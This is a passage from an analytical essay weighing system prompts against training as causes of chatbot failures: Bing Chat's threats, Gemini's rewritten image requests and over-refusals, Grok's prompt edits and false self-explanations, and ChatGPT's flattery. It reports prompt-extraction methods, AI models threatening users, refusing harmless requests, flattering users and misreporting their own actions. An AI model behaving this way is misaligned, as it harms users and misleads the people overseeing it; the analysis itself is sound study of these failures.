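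McGregor argues that hidden rules, earlier messages and the statistics of human speech online can explain every reply in the transcript. This is probably true, but it would be just as true of a polite conversation, because those three things cover nearly everything that goes into a model's answer. We therefore can't tell from them which one made Bing Chat different from other chatbots.

Willison's tentative guess was narrower. He suspected one line, which called for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Bing Chat was entertaining, but the same line also called for "positive" replies, and the next one warned against being "vague, controversial or off-topic". For the guess to be right, the model must have followed part of one line while ignoring the rest of it and the line after.

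Researchers could test the effect of the Sydney rules by giving them to a different model, or by giving Bing Chat's model different rules, and counting the hostile replies. Nobody seems to have published such a test. McGregor showed that a conversation can override an instruction in ChatGPT, which agreed never to write "two bits" and then did so as soon as the user typed "Shave and a haircut". That demonstration did not use Microsoft's rules or model.

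### Search results and long conversations

According to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*, a Reddit user called mirobin reported on February 13, 2023, that Bing Chat "gets very hostile" when asked to look up articles about Liu's extraction. Von Hagen received his threat the next day. A retrieved article about an attack on a chatbot is a natural beginning for a story in which the chatbot fights back.

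News of the leak wasn't enough by itself to make Bing Chat hostile, though. When the newsletter Stratechery asked whether von Hagen's tweets bothered it, Bing Chat replied that they didn't and that it appreciated "his curiosity and enthusiasm". Chance may not be the only reason for the milder reply, since the questioner was not von Hagen and the question did not ask Bing Chat to choose between its rules and anyone's safety. News of the leak wasn't necessary for a hostile reply either, since the *Avatar* argument was about a film.

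The search results also kept changing. In the LessWrong discussion *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that reports of the chatbot's wildest replies were now online, where its searches could find them and prompt similar replies. Anyone who repeated von Hagen's question a week later would have been testing the chatbot on different inputs.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, attributed Bing Chat's problems to sessions of 15 or more questions. It said that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes matched the tone of the user's messages. Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* reported that the company then limited sessions to five questions.

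Mikhail Parakhin, a manager on the Bing team, described a more specific fault on Twitter. He said "a tagging issue" made the model lose track of who had said what. In a quarrel it would keep quarrelling, and sometimes it predicted the user's next message instead of answering. This fits the *Avatar* conversation rather well, since "You are wasting my time" is what an exasperated user might have typed. If Parakhin was right, part of the fault lay in how the software marked the speakers, which no copy of the system prompt would reveal.

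Roose's conversation also fits Microsoft's account. In the transcript that McGregor reproduces, Bing said it was tired of its rules in reply to Roose's sixteenth message. But in the *Avatar* argument, Bing complained about wasted time in reply to the eighth message that Willison quotes, though he quotes only highlights, so the complaint may have come later in the full conversation. Bing probably threatened von Hagen in reply to his first message, since the threat opened with "Hello, this is Bing", an introduction that the rules reserved for the start of a conversation.

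The five-question limit doesn't show what caused the failures, because it would have cut off both Roose and the *Avatar* user before their conversations turned nasty, whatever the cause. Microsoft also seems to have changed the prompt. A later text that circulated as Bing Chat's instructions told it to refuse "argumentative discussions" and to end the conversation when it disagreed with the user. If the text is genuine, these are corrective instructions.

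### The training of Bing Chat's model

Gary Marcus, in a post republished by Communications of the ACM, asked why Bing Chat began misbehaving so quickly when the closely related ChatGPT seldom did so unless users tricked it. ChatGPT's post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward signal. Willison wondered whether Microsoft had relied on a prompt instead, and took the long list of rules as a hint that it had. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic puts Claude through extensive post-training and still gives it a very long prompt.

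In Branwen's detailed version of the training explanation, Bing Chat ran on an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had fine-tuned on sample dialogues, with little or no RLHF. Such fine-tuning trains a model to imitate conversations, but the model can still imitate other characters in its training data, including people who bicker and threaten. It has also not been trained with rewards to steer a bad conversation back to normal. The rules would then matter little, because the hostility would come from this incomplete training.

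Several pieces of evidence suggested that Branwen was right that Bing Chat had not been trained with RLHF. Microsoft launched the new Bing only ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, which left very little time to set up RLHF. Bing Chat's replies were full of repetition, which is common in models without RLHF. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering, described the safety work as fine-tuning, simulated conversations and automatic classification, and did not mention RLHF. Another participant in the discussion had tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy and found it in some of the models with further training but in none of the base models. Bing Chat was quite willing to contradict its users, so this result mildly supports Branwen.

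Later reports also supported the theory. Microsoft confirmed that the model was a version of GPT-4, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". This evidence falls short of the confirmation Branwen took it to be, because "more training" need not mean RLHF, and Microsoft could have used RLHF but rewarded the wrong personality. In March 2023 Parakhin wrote that Bing Chat's new modes involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts", so by then the company was changing the prompt and the training together.

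### The replies from India

Mollman (2023) reported in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had given hostile replies before Bing Chat launched. On November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after being compared with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta suggested reporting it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed".

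Mollman could not verify the replies. Microsoft did not comment on them, but it confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models. The forum post is also unlikely to be an imitation, because it predates the famous screenshots.

If the replies are genuine, the hostility did not depend on press coverage of the leak. Nobody outside Microsoft knows which model Gupta was using, so the replies could count for or against Branwen's theory. Parakhin said that the first Sydney ran on an older model, Turing-Megatron, and that the 2023 version ran on OpenAI's best model. If the older model produced Gupta's replies, an unfinished GPT-4 can't be the whole explanation, and something the two versions shared, such as rules or sample dialogues, becomes a more likely cause. If Microsoft had already switched to GPT-4, the replies fit Branwen's theory.

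Branwen also noted in 2024 that people had encountered Sydney-like characters in later models, including Claude 3 Opus, which presumably wasn't given Microsoft's rules. Those models could have learned the character from online accounts of Sydney, so these cases show only that such behavior doesn't require the original prompt.

The table compares the conversations by the two conditions that outsiders could observe.

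| Conversation | Long? | News of the leak involved? | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Avatar* argument | Moderately | No | Insulting |
| Von Hagen's question | No | Yes | Threatening |
| Stratechery's questions about von Hagen | Unclear | Yes | Calm |
| Roose's interview | Yes | Roose mentioned it | Resentful, then amorous |
| Gupta's complaint, 2022 | Unclear | No | Insulting |

Neither condition is present in every hostile conversation. Most plausibly, the model's training left it prone to quarrels, and long arguments, pointed questions and search results set them off. Some of the words it used came from its rules. The rules also make it unlikely that Microsoft had asked for a hostile character, but the widely circulated versions lack the sample dialogues, which could have shaped the chatbot's tone more strongly than a list of adjectives.

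### How words got into Gemini's image requests

A request for a picture in Gemini passed through two models. The chat model rewrote the user's request, and Imagen 2, Google's image generator, made a picture from the rewritten version. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* compared the chat model to a manager who adds a personal interpretation before handing the work on. Users ordinarily saw the picture but not the rewritten request.

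Gemini seemed to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to users' image requests before passing them to Imagen 2, according to Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024). If a user asked for a medieval British king, Imagen 2 might receive a request for a South Asian one. The picture would then be historically inaccurate even if it matched the prompt Imagen 2 received.

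About two weeks before Google paused Gemini's image feature on February 22, 2024, Peter Gostev posted a way to make Gemini reveal what it sent to the image model, according to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. Explicit mentions of different ethnicities had been added to users' requests. Gostev's post came before the outcry, so the additions can't have been a reaction to it.

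Maginative calls the text that Gostev obtained a "system prompt", but the chat model wrote it. An instruction telling the chat model to add ethnicities and genders would be a separate text, and the evidence that one existed is weaker. Ars Technica mentions an unnamed person on X who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe how the system worked, and it found the description consistent with what is known of system prompts. Tom's Guide noted that Google had not confirmed the instructions. Gemini could have produced a similar description from articles about OpenAI, which had publicly announced the same technique in 2022.

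The Verge also reported that when a user asked Gemini for a US senator from the 1800s, the text accompanying the images offered pictures of "diverse US senators". The user had not asked for diversity, and the image model does not write the chat text, so the word "diverse" came from the chat side of the system, unless Gemini was describing pictures it already had.

Some users looked for the added words in the pictures. An image model receives a single description, with nothing to separate the user's words from the additions. If a request ends with "with a sign that says", any words that follow become the text of the sign. In one example that circulated during the scandal, a request to Gemini for a historically accurate medieval English king with such a sign produced a sign reading "black african". The account was second-hand. If accurate, it shows that the words reached Imagen 2, but not which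 component added them. Such tricks were less necessary with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator in ChatGPT. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reports that ChatGPT could be seen editing requests to add gender and racial diversity when OpenAI released it.

### OpenAI's precedent

OpenAI introduced its technique in July 2022, after users of DALL-E 2 complained that requests for "CEOs" usually produced white men. To correct this bias, which the image model had learned from its training data, the system began to insert words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" into requests without showing the user. According to Platformer, companies also edit requests because they have users all over the world and don't know what sort of person each one expects to see.

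According to the announcement that Maginative quotes, OpenAI applied the technique when a request described a person, such as a "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. That condition would not have prevented Gemini's failure, because a request for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't specify a race either. The person who types it takes the race for granted. To avoid applying the technique to such a request, the system has to recognize what the historical setting implies.

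Ars Technica reported that OpenAI's technique also led to awkward pictures at first but attracted less attention, and that OpenAI refined its instructions over time. The article suggested that Google could tell Gemini not to add diversity to historical subjects. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it in the time available.

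### Google's explanation

The day after the pause, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google's "tuning" to make Gemini show a range of people had failed to allow for cases that should clearly not show one, and over time the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called this a "partial explanation", which is fair because Raghavan did not mention rewritten requests or a system prompt.

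"Tuning" could mean further training or rewording an instruction. The second cause, that the model grew more cautious "over time", is also vague. A deployed model's weights don't change by themselves, so the model must have had new training, new instructions or new filters, but Raghavan did not specify which.

The refusals matter because the added words can't explain them. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes a user who asked for a white family. Gemini replied that it could not "generate images that specify ethnicity or race", then drew a Black family on request. An instruction to add ethnicities would not make a model refuse to specify one, and general caution would not explain why it refused only the white family. There may have been another instruction, or training may have taught the chat model to treat the word "white" in such requests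 as a warning sign. Some refusals probably had a different cause. After the scandal broke, Gemini refused to draw Nazi-era German soldiers for The Verge, which looks like an emergency restriction.

### Where the push toward diversity came from

The leaked wording is compatible with several designs, and an outsider who saw only the rewritten request could not tell most of them apart.

| Possible source | What it would produce | How Google could test it |
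|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the chat model's system prompt | Added words in the rewritten request | Delete the instruction |
| A separate rewriting step, in code or another model | The same added words | Switch the step off and keep the prompt |
| Training of the chat model | The same added words | Delete any instruction and see if the words still appear |
| Training of Imagen 2 | Diverse people even without added words | Send the user's original wording straight to Imagen 2 |

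Gostev's discovery makes a bias in Imagen 2 less necessary as an explanation, since the model could simply have drawn what the request described. Imagen 2 may still have had such a bias, and Google may have used more than one method. An instruction in the system prompt seems the most likely source of the added words, because it is easy to write and fits both Gemini's reported description of itself and OpenAI's later practice. But the chat model could have added the same words if it had learned to do so in training.

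Later leaks can't establish what Gemini's prompt contained in February 2024. *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, an unconfirmed prompt for a later version, describes a different arrangement, in which the chat model only has to pass the request to an image model that evaluates it and has access to the whole conversation. In August 2025, another user asked Google's newly released image model for its base prompt and received a long text in several segments, but *Did Gemini 2.5 accidentally leak its prompt to me?* (2025) leaves open whether the model made it up.

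## Grok's failures in 2025 and 2026

xAI attributed three of Grok's failures in 2025 to prompt text that it said should not have been there, whereas Google did not mention a system prompt when it explained Gemini's images. In May 2025, xAI began publishing many of Grok's prompts, so outsiders could check some of what it said.

Grok's system prompt can differ depending on where people use it. Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply from the bot. Grok also has its own website and app, and other companies build products on its models through an API.

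### The instruction to ignore sources

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on the platform and had it show its "thought process". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok replied that it had an explicit instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns X and xAI, Grok's developer. Latin Times (2025) reproduced a February 23 post in which a user said the line was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results.

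xAI confirmed the change that day. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder, blamed a former OpenAI employee for pushing it through without approval, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*. Babuschkin wrote that the employee had thought it would help, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI had reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out. When Futurism then asked who spread the most disinformation on X, Grok named Musk as someone "frequently identified" as a major source. The instructions it disclosed no longer told it to ignore anything.

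This was a rough removal test, because it involved very few answers and Grok's search results may have changed in the meantime. But the line called for exactly the behavior that users saw, the company confirmed it, and the behavior stopped when the line was removed. None of Grok's later failures has such a clear explanation. Babuschkin's word is the only evidence of who wanted the line there, since the prompt can't show that.

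Grok had answered that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, which Babuschkin called a "really terrible and bad failure". By the time Futurism looked, the same prompt also included a corrective instruction to decline such questions because Grok was an AI.

Tests that April complicated the February case. Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training, but different search results or chance could also have softened a handful of answers. When someone called for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

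### The "white genocide" replies

For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok kept bringing up South Africa in its replies on X, even when users had asked about a baseball player's salary, HBO's name changes, a wrestling match or a picture of a dog. When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok apologized and then returned to South Africa. Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that CNBC got the same kind of reply when it tested Grok.

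Experts suspected that the prompt was the cause before xAI had commented. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who said that someone who wanted to change a bot's output very quickly, with no regard for side effects, would edit the prompt. Grok's repeated apologies fit this theory, because apologizing in one reply does not remove an instruction from the prompt for the next.

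Developers can also steer a model without editing its system prompt. Talking Points Memo's *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* lists filtering the training data and training on human rankings of answers, but both are slow, and Grok's behavior started and stopped within a day. A faster method is to amplify part of the model's internal activity. When Anthropic did this in 2024 with the part that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, the resulting version of Claude kept bringing up the bridge. From the outside, such a change could look much like an edited prompt.

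xAI settled the question late on Thursday. It stated that at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company did not name the person or quote the instruction. It restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on, so the public got the text without the line that had caused the trouble. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* notes that xAI did not disclose how the model had been changed, and the altered text does not seem to have come out since.

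The only available wording of the altered prompt came from Grok itself. In one version, the prompt instructed Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this view even in unrelated replies. Grok also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the altered text. But when CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote "white genocide", Grok answered that nobody had.

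The supposed instruction doesn't fit the replies very well either. In the answer about the baseball player, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described the narrative as "imagined". A model that had accepted the claim as real would probably not have added this. Grok may have followed only half of the instruction, or invented an instruction that matched what users already suspected. Once xAI restored the old prompt, the altered one was no longer part of the model's input, so anyone who asked about it could get only an invention or a copy that Grok had found on X.

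On May 15, Grok also expressed doubt that the Holocaust had killed six million Jews. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed the statement to the unauthorized change, but The Decoder reported that the company had not clarified whether the two were connected. The headlines in Czopek's list of sources attribute the "programming error" explanation to Grok itself.

Another possible cause is a line in the prompts that xAI published that week, which described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. If that line was already in use on May 15, it could have encouraged the reply without any unauthorized edit. But it was not enough to cause such replies every time. By May 21, with the prompts restored and public, The Decoder found Grok answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

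The edit to Grok's prompt almost certainly caused the South Africa replies. But without the text of the edit, nobody outside xAI can tell whether Grok followed the instruction or did something its author did not intend.

### Three explanations for the antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game. Some of these posts followed leading questions. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had celebrated children's deaths in a Texas flood, and Grok connected the surname with "anti-white" activism. A user then asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem. In other cases, Grok brought up the Nazis without such encouragement, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

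Several things changed at xAI within a few days:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 4 weekend | xAI adds a line about "politically incorrect" claims to Grok's published prompt |
| July 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | A code update adds a set of old instructions |
| July 8, morning | xAI notices the posts |
| July 8, afternoon | xAI turns off Grok's replies on X |
| July 9 | xAI launches Grok 4 |
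| July 11–12 | xAI blames the old instructions, and Musk blames the foundation model |

The published line, which instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", was the first suspected cause. The Verge reported it on July 7, so it cannot have been a reaction to the posts of July 8. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. xAI also seems to have removed the line from Grok 3's prompt afterward. But a company may remove an embarrassing line even if it did no harm, and this one did not call for praising Hitler, since it covered only claims that were "well substantiated".

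xAI's own explanation concerned different text. In a statement on Grok's X account, it said that an update to code "upstream" of the bot had added deprecated instructions (ones it had stopped using) to Grok's input for 16 hours. The statement lists eleven of them. After "multiple ablations and experiments", the company picked out three as the cause. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

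Willison (2025) notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the first of these three lines does not appear in the history of Grok's published prompts. Someone who searched the published text for a cause would have found the line about "politically incorrect" claims instead, and could easily have stopped looking because it is so similar to the line xAI blamed.

xAI's explanation is the best supported of the three. The old instructions went in hours before the posts appeared, and the company ran experiments on them. It also reported that no other service using its models was affected, which makes new training an unlikely cause.

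But xAI did not publish how often Grok produced hateful posts with all eleven instructions, how often it did so without the three, or how many runs it made. So we can't tell whether each of the three lines did harm by itself or only in combination with the others. The published line was presumably in the prompt throughout, so if the old instructions were harmful only alongside it, the experiments would not have revealed its part in the failure.

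Grok's recovery doesn't settle this question either. Within days, xAI had deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding code, launched a new model and apparently removed the published line. Any one of these changes alone might have fixed the problem.

The statement also quotes the first line inconsistently, as "You tell like it is" in one place and "You tell it like it is" in another. It later mentions an instruction to "follow the tone and context", but none of the eleven instructions contains those words. These slips don't change the meaning, but a copy of the original file would have been better evidence.

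None of the eleven instructions mentions Jews, Hitler or race. When Grok wrote "every damn time" about a Jewish surname, it was repeating an existing antisemitic meme, which it must have picked up in training or from posts on X. In a July 12 post reproduced by Maginative (2025), Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is another name for a base model, so Musk was blaming the training data.

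This appears to contradict xAI's statement that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". The two are compatible if xAI meant only that nobody had changed the weights that night. The same weights can behave acceptably with one prompt and badly with another, and still be much more prone to this failure than another company's model. Musk may also have been talking about Grok's politics in general, since he complained in the post about extremes on both sides.

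Three days earlier, Musk had instead said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which fits xAI's finding about the tone of earlier posts. According to Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue*, it is too simple to blame either Grok's tendency to please users or the hateful material online, and that seems right. The old instructions probably set off Grok's posts, while the training data and users' posts supplied much of what it wrote. Researchers could separate these causes by giving several companies' models the eleven instructions and the same threads.

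Willison found the "politically incorrect" line in Grok 4's prompt on July 11 and was surprised, because xAI had just removed it from Grok 3's. Grok 4 did not repeat the outburst, but this does not show that the line was harmless. Grok 4 was a different model, the old instructions were gone, and Willison was using the app, where there was no hostile thread on X for Grok to imitate. Few people would have expected the line to produce hateful posts reliably, and the comparison suggests at most that it does not.

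### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

When asked about the Israel-Palestine conflict, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering, though its system prompt contained no instruction to do so. In *Grok* (2025), Willison describes signing up for the app and asking for a one-word answer to the question "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict". Grok's displayed reasoning included a web search for Musk's stance and a search of X limited to Musk's posts. It then answered "Israel". This happened on Willison's first attempt, and two other users had shown similar results. In another user's example, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

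Willison asked Grok for its prompt and found no hidden instruction to consult Musk, which would have been the simplest explanation. On controversial subjects, the prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides, so searching for one man's opinion went against it. Willison then asked for the instructions for Grok's search tool, which did not mention Musk either. This was not conclusive, because an extracted prompt can leave out a line, but Grok had repeated its prompt readily, and the prompt allowed it to do so if a user asked.

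Willison's best guess was that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify itself as Grok 4, made by xAI, and Musk as xAI's owner. To test this, Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support". Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, and produced a long answer with a table of arguments on each side, despite the request for one word. This is what we would expect if his guess were right, since the new question was no longer about Grok's own opinion. However, Willison reported only one run of each wording, and the example in which Grok answered "Palestine" shows how much answers to the same question could vary.

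According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), other users saw Grok 4 search for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango. The mango question was uncontroversial and didn't contain the word "you", so it doesn't show whether the subject or the wording made the difference. A better test would ask about controversial and uncontroversial subjects, each with and without "you", and run each combination many times.

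The prompt may still have contributed, because it began by identifying the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI". If Willison was right, the model's reasoning started from this line, and the model knew from training that Musk owns xAI. Deleting the company's name would show whether the line mattered. Few people looking for a cause would think to test this line, because nearly every chatbot's prompt begins the same way.

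xAI came to much the same conclusion as Willison. On July 13, The Decoder found a developer's comment in Grok's updated prompt, which said that relying on its developers' public statements was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". So xAI regarded the new prompt text as a temporary remedy for a fault in the model. Two days later the company explained that Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. Willison (2025), in *xAI*, reproduces the line it added, which requires answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

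The origin of this corrective instruction is unusually well documented. Without the dates and the comment, a reader might think the prompt's mention of Musk was what first drew the model's attention to him.

xAI disclosed a second fault at the same time. When users asked for Grok's surname, it had none, so it searched the web, and its searches picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The earlier failure had caused a new one through the search results, without the three lines that xAI had blamed. The company told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. It later added the words "even when asked", which suggests that the first version had not worked well enough.

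### Published prompts in the lawsuits of 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photos of real women and children to show them in bikinis or less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which seemed to show children. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) cites these figures in announcing a lawsuit against xAI.

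This time, critics had a published prompt to examine. In *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, Belanger found Grok's safety instructions on GitHub. The instructions forbade Grok to help anyone who clearly intended to create or distribute child sexual abuse material. They also told it to "assume good intent" and stated that the words "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage.

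Alex Georges, who runs a company that sells safeguards for AI products, told Belanger that users could easily get around the ban by hiding their intent. Georges also argued that innocent requests could produce harmful images. If the training data associated swimming lessons with children and models with revealing clothes, a request for a "girl model taking swimming lessons" could produce an abusive image. Rewriting the system prompt would not be enough to prevent this, and Georges recommended separate systems to check both requests and images. Georges has a commercial interest in this advice and admitted to not knowing how xAI's safeguards worked, but the point about training does not depend on that.

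In X's first official response, its safety team blamed users for the child sexual abuse material (CSAM) Grok had generated and threatened to suspend them, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The response did not mention the system prompt.

On January 23, a woman whose photo Grok had altered sued xAI. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) quotes another published file, under which Grok has "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless text elsewhere specifies otherwise. The complaint notes that the safety instructions ban abuse material involving children but not fake images of women. From this, the lawyers conclude that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok to make any adult sexual content a user requested.

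The quoted text permitted the images but did not instruct the model to make them. Deleting the permission might have changed nothing if the model would have made them anyway. The complaint also blames unfiltered training data, inadequate testing before release, and missing filters for requests and finished images. It alleges that fixing any one of these problems would have prevented the images. If that is true, the prompt was at most one of several contributing causes.

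It is also unclear whether the bot was using this text. The quoted file is named for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, and the complaint does not establish that the bot received the same instructions when it edited photos. xAI had last updated its published prompts on November 18, 2025, five weeks before it opened the editing feature to all X users on December 24. It may have written new instructions for the feature without publishing them.

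Michigan Public (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. According to the complaint, those companies' prompts reportedly contain detailed instructions against such images. If both reports are accurate, this kind of failure can happen without a permissive prompt. A permissive prompt could still help explain why the problem was so much larger on X, although that probably had a lot to do with Grok posting the results publicly.

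Lieff Cabraser's March 2026 suit alleges that xAI "configured the model's system prompt to assume 'good intent'" when users mentioned teenagers or girls. It is unclear whether that prompt was used to make the abusive images of the three plaintiffs, because the man who made them used another company's app, which ran on xAI's technology, and that company could have supplied its own prompt. xAI does add text to some requests that reach its models through the API, so its safety instructions may have been included too, but someone would have to find the request to know.

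*Tennessee Teens Bring Class-Action Suit Against Elon Musk and xAI* (Yona, 2026) reports that xAI posted the instructions quoted in the suit in November 2025 and that police arrested the suspect in late December. Any images made before November would have come from a model with earlier instructions.

We can learn little about the prompt's role from the changes xAI made in January. On January 8 it limited image editing on X to paying subscribers, and a week later it announced that Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothes in some places. The second rule depended on the user's location, so ordinary code probably enforced at least part of it. When NPR later tried the request "put her in a bikini", Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused, while the free version of Grok showed an image-loading error. A filter, a limit on free accounts or a malfunction could have caused that error.

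The published prompts are better evidence of what xAI was willing to allow than of what caused the images. That may be enough for some of the legal claims, since a court deciding whether a company was careless will want to know what precautions it took. To establish the cause, the plaintiffs would need the full inputs for those images and tests with the disputed prompt lines removed. They may wait a long time for these, since in the summer of 2026 xAI was trying to halt the case in San José and move it to Texas, according to *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (KQED, 2026).

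New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX on December 1, 2026. The allegations described in MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) concern the images and years of warnings that the companies supposedly ignored, so they don't depend on the wording of a prompt.

### Grok's accounts of its own behavior

In nearly all of these episodes, people asked Grok what had gone wrong, and reporters often quoted its answers, which have been unreliable. On the evening of July 8, 2025, Grok attributed its antisemitic posts to an error "from an earlier model iteration", but xAI later blamed instructions and ruled out the model. After xAI published its explanation, Grok's answers began to cite "deprecated code", as the company had. Grok had probably retrieved the statement or received new instructions, so its agreement does not independently confirm xAI's account.

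In August 2025, X briefly suspended Grok's account. Gizmodo (2025) reported that Grok gave users at least three contradictory reasons, including that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide. VICE reported that Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Musk had an interest in dismissing the more political explanation, but he was right about Grok, which had no access to the actual reason.

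The clearest example comes from the January 2026 complaint. When the plaintiff complained to Grok about the altered photo, it denied making the image, denied posting any images since January 1, and claimed that it could not create or edit images at all. The picture stayed up on X for three days. Around the same time, Grok posted an apology for an image of two young girls because a user had asked for one, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out. Many people took the post as an official apology. Grok also claimed that xAI was "urgently fixing" its safeguards, although the company had announced no fixes.

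Leading questions make such answers even less useful. In July 2025, an anonymous subscriber asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt, and it replied that it couldn't show it. When the subscriber asked whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, Grok answered, "Yes." Willison at first took this as a change of policy at xAI, then added that the cause might be a display bug, because the app seemed to mishandle the markup in the prompt. He also noted that when Heavy did produce a prompt, it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search.

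A chatbot can sometimes report its current instructions accurately, which is how the February 2025 line became public. But it can't look up a prompt that the company has since replaced, and it can't see the code that assembled its input or the training that set its weights. It will usually answer questions about them anyway. *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* adds that language models invent explanations even for their own reasoning, and that their answers can change greatly with the phrasing of the question.

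The Grok account on X can't inspect Grok's other products either. In August 2026, some users of Grok's website received paragraphs of gibberish. According to *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), xAI did not answer a request for comment, but the Grok account on X, which did not have the problem, called it a rare and temporary glitch. The account also cited an official status page that showed every service working normally. Reporters had only this explanation, which was a guess by a separate deployment of the chatbot.

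Courts now have to decide how much weight to give such statements. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation over false accusations by its chatbot Bard. He also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, a claim he got from the chatbot. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court declined to dismiss the case. She said it was too early to rule out that Google's AI "can review and understand its own programming" (Claims Journal, 2026). The ruling came before either side had to produce evidence, so it does not endorse the theory. Google's training records and prompts could show whether anyone had singled Starbuck out, unlike further answers from the chatbot.

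## Failures whose cause lay in training

In late April 2025, ChatGPT began to praise almost anything its users told it. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for feedback on an outline and being told that the material was "amazing", "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". OpenAI eventually traced the problem to training. Within days of the change, a leaked prompt line had seemed to explain the flattery, and an OpenAI employee had publicly blamed the system prompt, but the line was older than the update that caused the flattery.

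### The line about the user's "vibe"

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. After the weekend, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced a first fix for the model's "glazing", slang for excessive praise. McLaughlin wrote that the system message used at launch "had unintended behavior effects" and that the company had since found an antidote.

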